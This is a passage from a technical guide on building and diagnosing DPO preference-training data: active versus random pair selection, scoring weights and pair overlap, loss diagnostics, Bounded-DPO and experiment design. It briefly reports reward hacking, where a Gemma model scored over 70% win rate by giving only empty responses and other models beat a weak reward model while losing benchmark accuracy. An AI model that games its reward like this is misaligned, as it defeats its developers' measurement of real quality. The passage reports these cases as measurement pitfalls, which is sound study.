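Jin and colleagues tested the rule by training LLaMA2-7B to imitate how particular people write abstracts, reviews and headlines. They sampled ten candidates per prompt and scored each by its ROUGE overlap with what the person wrote. Their models' ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared words, were 7–17% higher than those of the best competing method on each of four tasks. Choosing the largest score margin and ignoring the weight did nearly as well (0.448 for both versions on abstracts, and 0.251 against 0.264 on headlines), so most of the gain came from using the quality score. The training score was also one of the test measures, which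 favours any method that uses it. Since the method uses one pair per prompt, the experiment measures performance per pair and doesn't test whether the method reduces the number of labels needed.

Jin and colleagues note that their argument holds only for small steps and assumes that the model stays close to the one that generated the candidates. They also note that choosing a pair from a pool, rather than at random, biases the estimate of the best direction. They don't claim that every selected pair improves the model.

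The right-angle assumption matters most for similar responses. If the two gradients have equal length and the cosine between them is c, the exact inner product contains an extra factor of 1 − c. When c is 0.8, a step produces only a fifth of the gain that the simplified formula predicts. The rule therefore gives near-copies too high a score, and anyone choosing between similar and dissimilar candidates could correct for this by multiplying the score by an estimate of 1 − c.

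### When random pairs do as well

Active learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists about a dozen recent methods, some of them designed for DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with choosing pairs at random.

In the online DPO runs, the active method first picks the prompts where the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Both methods received the same number of labels. The experiments covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of task, and judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5, with three random seeds for each combination.

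Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than actively selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Random selection was therefore at least as efficient per label. It was also faster, with a cycle of selection and training taking 9 seconds, compared with 181 seconds for the active method.

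The active method's preference for large gaps may be part of the problem. A label that agrees with a large existing margin contributes little to training, while one that disagrees gets a large weight, which helps only if the label is right.

Active selection did best in runs that were prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and hardly changed with active selection. The standard deviation with random pairs was 15.9 points, roughly what you would get from one disastrous run and two normal ones. This kind of failure may not show up in win rates. In one run with the same model and judge, Gemma's win rate rose above 70% even though it ended up giving only empty responses.

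Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile runs more stable, but the evidence is weak. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six combinations with random pairs and in three with active selection. With so few large drops, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also tested only one active method, so another might do better.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) had more success with two methods that select responses likely to differ in quality. DPO on the selected pairs reached similar benchmark results with substantially fewer labels, though the methods did not reduce the work of generating responses. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset and also did well with random pairs.

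The two studies may differ because their active methods select pairs by different criteria. A large gap in implicit reward shows only that the model's probabilities for the two responses have changed by different amounts, whereas a large expected gap in quality tends to come with a better chosen response, the main driver of performance in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. A builder who can estimate response quality in advance therefore has good reason to select pairs before labelling them. Without such an estimate, random pairs are the sensible default, at least when the model being trained writes all the responses.

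### How a change in scoring changes the pairs

Scores influence ordinary DPO only through the pairs that the builder makes from them. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, work out what this means when a builder ranks responses by a weighted sum of two scores, wF + M. Changing w matters only when it changes the order of some responses. Responses i and j swap places at

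w = −(Mᵢ − Mⱼ) / (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)

Suppose response A has F = 0.9 and M = 0.4, B has F = 0.3 and M = 0.7, and C has 0.1 for both. A and B swap ranks at w = 0.5, and C is always last. Best-versus-worst pairing gives B over C when w is between 0 and 0.5, so raising w from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the pair, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces B with A as the chosen response. In a large dataset the swaps usually happen at many different weights, but if many prompts have similar candidates, a small change in w could change a large share of the pairs at once.

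When two datasets are the same size, the share of pairs they have in common (their overlap) limits how much their average gradients can differ for the same model. If no single pair's gradient is longer than G, the averages differ by at most 2G × (1 − overlap), which is a tenth of G at 95% overlap. These differences can build up over many training steps, so a high overlap doesn't guarantee that the trained models will be alike.

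Cieślak and Łubiński trained models to design engines and programs for processing heart signals (ECGs). They compared weighted sums with a "gate", which requires a design to be feasible, then ranks designs by the other score. Each rule produced 4,000 pairs. The table shows how often the best of 16 designs, picked by a common evaluator, met all the requirements.

| Task and model | Pairs shared with gate | Success with weighted sum | Success with gate |
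|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, Llama | 92% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| ECG, Phi | 80% | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| ECG, Phi | 31% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Engine, Qwen | 21% | 57.1% | 75.8% |
| Engine, Qwen | 15% | 77.0% | 75.8% |

When most of the pairs were the same, the results were the same too. The Llama row is weak evidence, though, because that model mostly produced one generic program whatever the requirements were. The last dataset shared only 15% of its pairs with the gate and worked just as well, so a low overlap doesn't predict failure.

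The engine dataset with 21% overlap used the weight that was best at picking a single winner from a pool of designs. It still made poor training data, because a preference pair also needs a useful loser. Builders can easily miss this if they tune a scoring rule by how well it picks the best response. After any change to the scoring, they can rebuild the pairs and compute the overlap before starting another training run. If nearly all the pairs are unchanged, they are unlikely to learn much from a new run.

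### Does similarity matching save data?

Ran and colleagues' claim that matching makes DPO more data-efficient remains untested. The best evidence is Huang and Goyal's re-pairing of existing responses, which improved performance with the same number of pairs and no new labels. But this doesn't show how many ordinary pairs would be needed to perform as well.

In theory, matching could help or hurt. It makes each update less noisy, but the factor of 1 − c means that a step on two similar responses also achieves less, even when it points in exactly the right direction. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller steps, up to the point where training becomes unstable.

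Matching can also reduce the number of training pairs needed while wasting labels. In a pipeline like MCCE's, the builder scores every candidate and then discards those outside the similarity band. This matters little when a program does the scoring, but human labels can be expensive. If they are, it makes more sense to measure similarity first and send only the matched pairs to the judges. Some labels will still go to pairs too close in quality to use, because the score margins can't be known in advance.

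## Checking a training run and testing a pairing rule

Training can go badly even with carefully built pairs, and the loss curve alone won't show why. A few extra measurements will distinguish most of the possible causes. A controlled experiment is needed to tell whether a pairing rule such as similarity matching helps.

### What to log

A builder should record at least these quantities:

- The loss, both batch by batch and as a running average.
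- The DPO margin, including its spread across pairs.
- The log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, separately. Cai and colleagues track this for each side of the pair, as the log-probability at a checkpoint minus its value at the start.
- The gradient norm, which is the length of each batch's gradient, before the software clips it.
- Accuracy on held-out pairs, whose prompts don't appear in the training data.

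It also helps to compute all of these on two fixed sets, for example 200 training pairs and 200 held-out pairs. The pairs in a fixed set stay the same, so any change in their loss must come from the model.

Accuracy can mean the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin, or the share in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. A positive margin shows only that the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference model did. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the loss can fall substantially without improving the second measure. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin passes 2, by which point the pair's loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127. A difference in length can easily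 produce a gap of 20, so the second measure may stay well below 100% even in a good run.

### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss levels off early, and many margins are strongly negative | Reversed or contradictory labels | Relabel 100 random pairs and the 100 with the most negative margins | Correct or drop bad labels, or put the reason for the disagreement in the prompt |
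| Loss jumps when new pairs arrive, then falls | New pairs start with large negative margins | Compute their margins before training, and watch the loss on a fixed set of old pairs | None if the old pairs are unaffected, otherwise mix old and new pairs |
| Batch loss swings, but fixed-set loss is smooth | Small batches of uneven difficulty | Freeze the model and compute the loss on several batches | None, or larger batches |
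| Fixed-set loss and gradient norm both swing | Learning rate too high, or a few extreme pairs | Rerun from a checkpoint at half the rate, then at the old rate without the extreme pairs | Whichever change worked |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fall | Likelihood displacement | Read new samples, and check whether near-copies fall most | Drop the riskiest pairs or change the loss |
| Margin grows only because the rejected response falls | Rejected responses too easy, or unlike the model's own | Measure accuracy on held-out pairs with better rejected responses | Replace the rejected responses or limit their effect |
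| Training loss near zero, held-out accuracy flat | Memorisation, or a shortcut such as length | See how well length and layout alone predict the labels | Fewer epochs or better-balanced pairs |

The loss floor from reversed labels (0.611 when 30% are reversed) is easiest to see in the first epoch. In later epochs the model can get below it by memorising the individual wrong labels, so the training loss looks healthy even though the labels are no better.

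Held-out accuracy can also miss bad labels, because a few random errors barely change it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports tests in which Pythia-2.8B learned from Anthropic's dialogues with more and more of the labels reversed. With random reversals, DPO's accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.3%, 62.9%, 58.5% and finally 57.0%. Errors that follow a pattern are much more harmful. When the reversals depended on response length, accuracy dropped straight to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

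A builder can find suspicious labels with Luo and colleagues' agreement score, tanh(m/2), where m is the margin. The score runs from −1, where the model confidently contradicts the label, to +1, where it confidently agrees. A margin of −3 gives a score of −0.91. The score should come from a model that hasn't been trained on the pair. This kind of check misses many errors and flags some correct labels, so relabelling the flagged pairs is safer than deleting them.

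### Why a smooth loss is weak evidence

Easy pairs produce a smooth loss curve. For example, if every rejected response is gibberish, the model soon learns to separate it from the chosen one, and the loss falls steadily without the answers improving.

The loss can also fall while the chosen responses become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured how log-probabilities changed when Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic's dialogues. The method it proposes, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected response that is already very unlikely. The last column of the table shows the loss that a pair with these average changes would have at β = 0.1.

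| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Unrelated responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 | 0.21 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 | 0.36 |

DPO has the larger margin and the lower loss, but it has made the chosen responses about 150,000 times less likely, whereas training with the gate has made them about three times more likely. Someone who compared only the loss or the margin would therefore pick the wrong run.

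The decline can continue long after the model has learned the pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run that trained GPT-2 Medium on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs.

| Epoch | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

With β = 0.1, the growth in the gap by epoch 100 gives a margin of about 4.2 and a loss of 0.014. The chosen responses still lost another 27.8 units after that. Nobody would normally train for 1,000 epochs, but the log shows that a loss near zero doesn't stop the drift.

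Loss on held-out pairs is not much more informative. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. The combination with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.53 across 11 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best combination and 1 the worst. For the smallest model, it was the worst combination on the chat benchmarks. Held-out loss is a poor guide partly because its formula includes β, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable, but it was inconsistent even when β was fixed.

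### How the chosen and rejected gradients interact

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, tried to explain why rejected responses dominate DPO training. Write π⁺ and π⁻ for the policy's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Differentiating the loss with respect to each gives

(∂L/∂π⁻) / (∂L/∂π⁺) = −π⁺/π⁻

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the chosen one. Yan and colleagues derive three effects from this, which give the paper its name. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and the lost probability disperses to responses outside the data.

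The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because it uses raw probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are −βσ(−m) and +βσ(−m), which are always equal and opposite. Training updates the model's parameters and changes the probabilities only indirectly. For single tokens, the two gradients are of similar scale, according to the paper's own appendix.

Some imbalance remains because unlikely tokens get a stronger push on their logits. The push on a chosen token fades as the token becomes likely, while the push on a rejected token approaches its maximum as the token becomes unlikely. The pair's weight eventually shrinks both pushes, but slowly if β is small. With β = 0.1 and no change in the chosen response's probability, the rejected response must become a million times less likely before the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

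To watch the process, Yan and colleagues built a toy model, a three-layer network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, but with longer training their probability fell and that of the two unseen responses rose. This effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, which imitated on-policy data. The best response's probability then peaked at about 0.6. The effect was worse when either kind started at 0.02, which imitated off-policy data.

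They then tested two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on mathematics. The 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 selected the best and worst to make 5,826 pairs. In the other datasets, textbook solutions replaced the chosen answers, answers from a Qwen model replaced the rejected ones, or both. The table shows the percentage of test answers that received full marks, and the average change in log-probability per token for the 33B model.

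| Chosen / rejected | 13B score | 33B score | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | 7.9 | 29.9 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Textbook / Baichuan | 4.8 | 29.2 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | 4.3 | 28.2 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Textbook / Qwen | 3.2 | 28.6 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Pairs written entirely by Baichuan worked best for both models, and their rejected responses lost the least probability, as Yan and colleagues predicted. But this was also the only dataset on which the chosen responses became less likely, and the same was true for the 13B model. A small fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore no reason to stop a run. A fall is worrying if it is large or if the model's new samples get worse.

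How fast the rejected responses fall doesn't explain everything either. For the 13B model, they fell fastest with textbook solutions against Baichuan's answers, yet that dataset came second. The 13B model also never trained on its own answers. It gave the 33B model's chosen answers an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, against −0.36 from the 33B model, so these pairs were less on-policy than their label suggests.

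Yan and colleagues' training curves also show that a low loss can be misleading. In a second epoch on the mathematics pairs, training accuracy reached 100% and the loss was very small, but held-out accuracy had almost stopped rising.

### Limiting the rejected response with Bounded-DPO

When labels are wrong or length predicts which response wins, the builder should fix the pairs. Changing the loss makes more sense when chosen responses lose too much probability, the labels are sound and new responses would be expensive.

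Bounded-DPO, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking DPO*, stops the model from gaining much by suppressing the rejected response. In the margin, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λπ(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x)

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a ratio of 4. Training then lowers them to 0.2 and 0.001. The ratio rises to 200, which is a big improvement under the DPO objective. With λ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.0505, so the ratio in Bounded-DPO is 3.96, slightly worse than at the start.

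For a single pair, this limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. If the loss never rises above its starting value, π(y⁺)/π_mix(y⁻) can't fall below π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻). Since π_mix(y⁻) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), the chosen response's probability can't fall below (1 − λ) times its original value. With λ = 0.5, it can't fall by more than half. Other pairs can still lower it when training uses a whole dataset.

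In the main tests, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and used the IFEval benchmark to measure how well they followed precise instructions. They also trained the smaller model on reasoning data and tested it on GSM8K. Here, DPO + SFT means DPO with an added supervised term, and DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

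| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + SFT | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first every time, but by small margins, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 25% has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

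The bound also changes what the model learns. With λ = 0.5, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most β ln 2 to the margin, or 0.07 when β = 0.1, so nearly all of a large margin must come from making the chosen response more likely. Bounded-DPO therefore suits pairs whose chosen responses are good enough to imitate, but is a poor choice for learning from the difference between two weak responses, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

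Yan and colleagues suggest a simpler way to restrain the rejected response by giving it a smaller β than the chosen one. Lowering the rejected response's β from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the 33B model's score only from 29.9% to 30.1%. On a poetry task, going below 0.08 made the results worse. With two values of β, the normalising term Z(x) also no longer cancels, so part of the original justification for the loss no longer holds.

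### Adding a supervised term

A more direct way to protect the chosen response is to add supervised fine-tuning to the loss:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y⁺ | x)

The total push on the chosen response's log-probability is then βσ(−m) + α. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO contributes 0.05. If α is 1, the supervised term contributes 20 times as much, and its share grows as DPO's weight shrinks. In a small experiment by Cho and colleagues, which ran for 100 epochs, this pushed the probabilities of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference. The right α also depends on whether the software sums or averages the supervised term over the response's tokens. For a 200-token response, averaging makes the effect of the same α 200 times smaller.

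Alternating the two losses may work better than adding them. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice mathematics questions. Under plain DPO, its explanations of students' mistakes grew longer and less natural over three epochs. The table shows how often the model produced the exact wrong answer that matched a given mistake, averaged over five splits of the data. The fixed pairs came from teachers' answers and the refreshed ones from the model itself.

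| Training | Fixed pairs (%) | Refreshed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| DPO and supervised loss together | 49.1 | 49.6 |
| Alternating by batch | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Alternating by epoch | 51.4 | 51.6 |

The improvement with fixed pairs shows that new data wasn't the only cause. Parikh and colleagues think the two losses can conflict when combined. Alternating the losses and using a small α are both easy to try, provided the chosen responses are correct. If the labels are reversed, a supervised term would teach the model to copy the wrong answers.

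### Giving shared words less weight

When two responses differ in only a few words, the builder can reduce the influence of the rest. In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) compare each token's embedding with those of all the tokens in the other response. The token's score S is the highest similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Tokens with high scores get a weight of (1 − S)², those in the middle get 1, and those with low scores get 1 + S. A shared word with a score of 0.9 therefore gets a weight of 0.01. A small added network learns the two thresholds that separate these groups.

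(Anyone implementing this should follow the text and rescale over all the token comparisons in a pair. The printed formula divides by each token's own range, which would give every token a score of 1.)

On Arena-Hard, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 26.0% with DPO to 41.0%, and the instruction-tuned version's from 29.6% to 42.7%. The length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval were smaller, at 5.9 and 2.2 points. Random weights did worse than plain DPO on both benchmarks, so reweighting tokens doesn't always help. But the loss that trains the thresholds also includes a supervised fine-tuning term, which makes the chosen response more likely. Li and colleagues found that all the parts contributed, so the token weights alone don't account for the full gain.

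This method is most attractive for pairs that must be close, such as a correct tool call and one with a wrong parameter. But it compares words without their context. "Paris is larger than Lyon" and "Lyon is larger than Paris" contain the same words, so it would give every token almost no weight. When the error is in the word order, a builder would do better to shorten the shared text or choose another rejected response.

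None of these changes should be the default yet. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives, including DPOP, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. None was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test could easily have missed real gains. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. An equally variable method would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance, and one alternative's lead of 4.1 points was not significant.

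### A fair test of similarity matching

Nobody has yet shown that matching on similarity, rather than another factor that changed with it, makes DPO work better. An experiment to settle this would use the same starting model and prompts throughout, and build several datasets from a single pool of scored candidates, with perhaps ten responses per prompt. For example, one prompt might have candidates A to E, with scores of 8.6, 7.9, 6.5, 6.4 and 3.1.

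| Arm | Pair | Score margin | Pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | B over D | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Best-versus-worst | A over E | 5.5 | 0.30 |
| Margin-matched | A over D | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Similarity-matched | A over C | 2.1 | 0.82 |

Earlier studies lack the margin-matched arm. This arm keeps the chosen response from the similarity-matched pair but replaces the rejected response with another that has nearly the same score, picked without looking at similarity. This rules out differences in margin or in the quality of the chosen response. Every arm should use the same prompts, number of pairs, batch size and number of training steps. If one arm can't form a pair for a prompt, all of them should drop that prompt.

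Learning rate and β are an exception and should be tuned separately for each arm. Mahadik and colleagues found, with both the 8B and the 14B model, that the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst of the nine they compared for another. Matched pairs also tend to produce smaller updates, so a shared learning rate could favour either arm. Each arm should get the same number of tuning attempts, using prompts kept out of the final test. Short runs can narrow the choice, since the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

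The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary. Mohsin and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, far below Li's 2.27. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, an experiment would need about 20 runs per arm if its results varied as much as Li's, but three if the variation were as small as Mohsin and colleagues report. A pilot with five seeds would give a first estimate of the variation.

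Comparing arms seed by seed can reduce the noise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained models to describe their own internal activity. DPO improved one score by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, and the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.010. The builder should also check that changing the seed changes the run. Li found that supposedly different runs were identical because of a fault in how the software passed the seed to its data sampler.

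Final performance should be the main outcome, measured by something other than the scorer used to build the pairs. Oh and colleagues saw models win more than 90% of comparisons according to a weak reward model while losing over 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks. Loss variance is also worth reporting, but only if it is measured on the same held-out pairs for every arm, since matched pairs may give a steadier loss just by being more uniform.

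The decisive comparison is between the similarity-matched and margin-matched arms. If they perform equally well and both beat best-versus-worst pairing, the improvement came from avoiding extreme rejected responses. If similarity matching gives a smoother loss on the common pairs but does not improve the answers, there is little reason to discard candidates to get closer matches.
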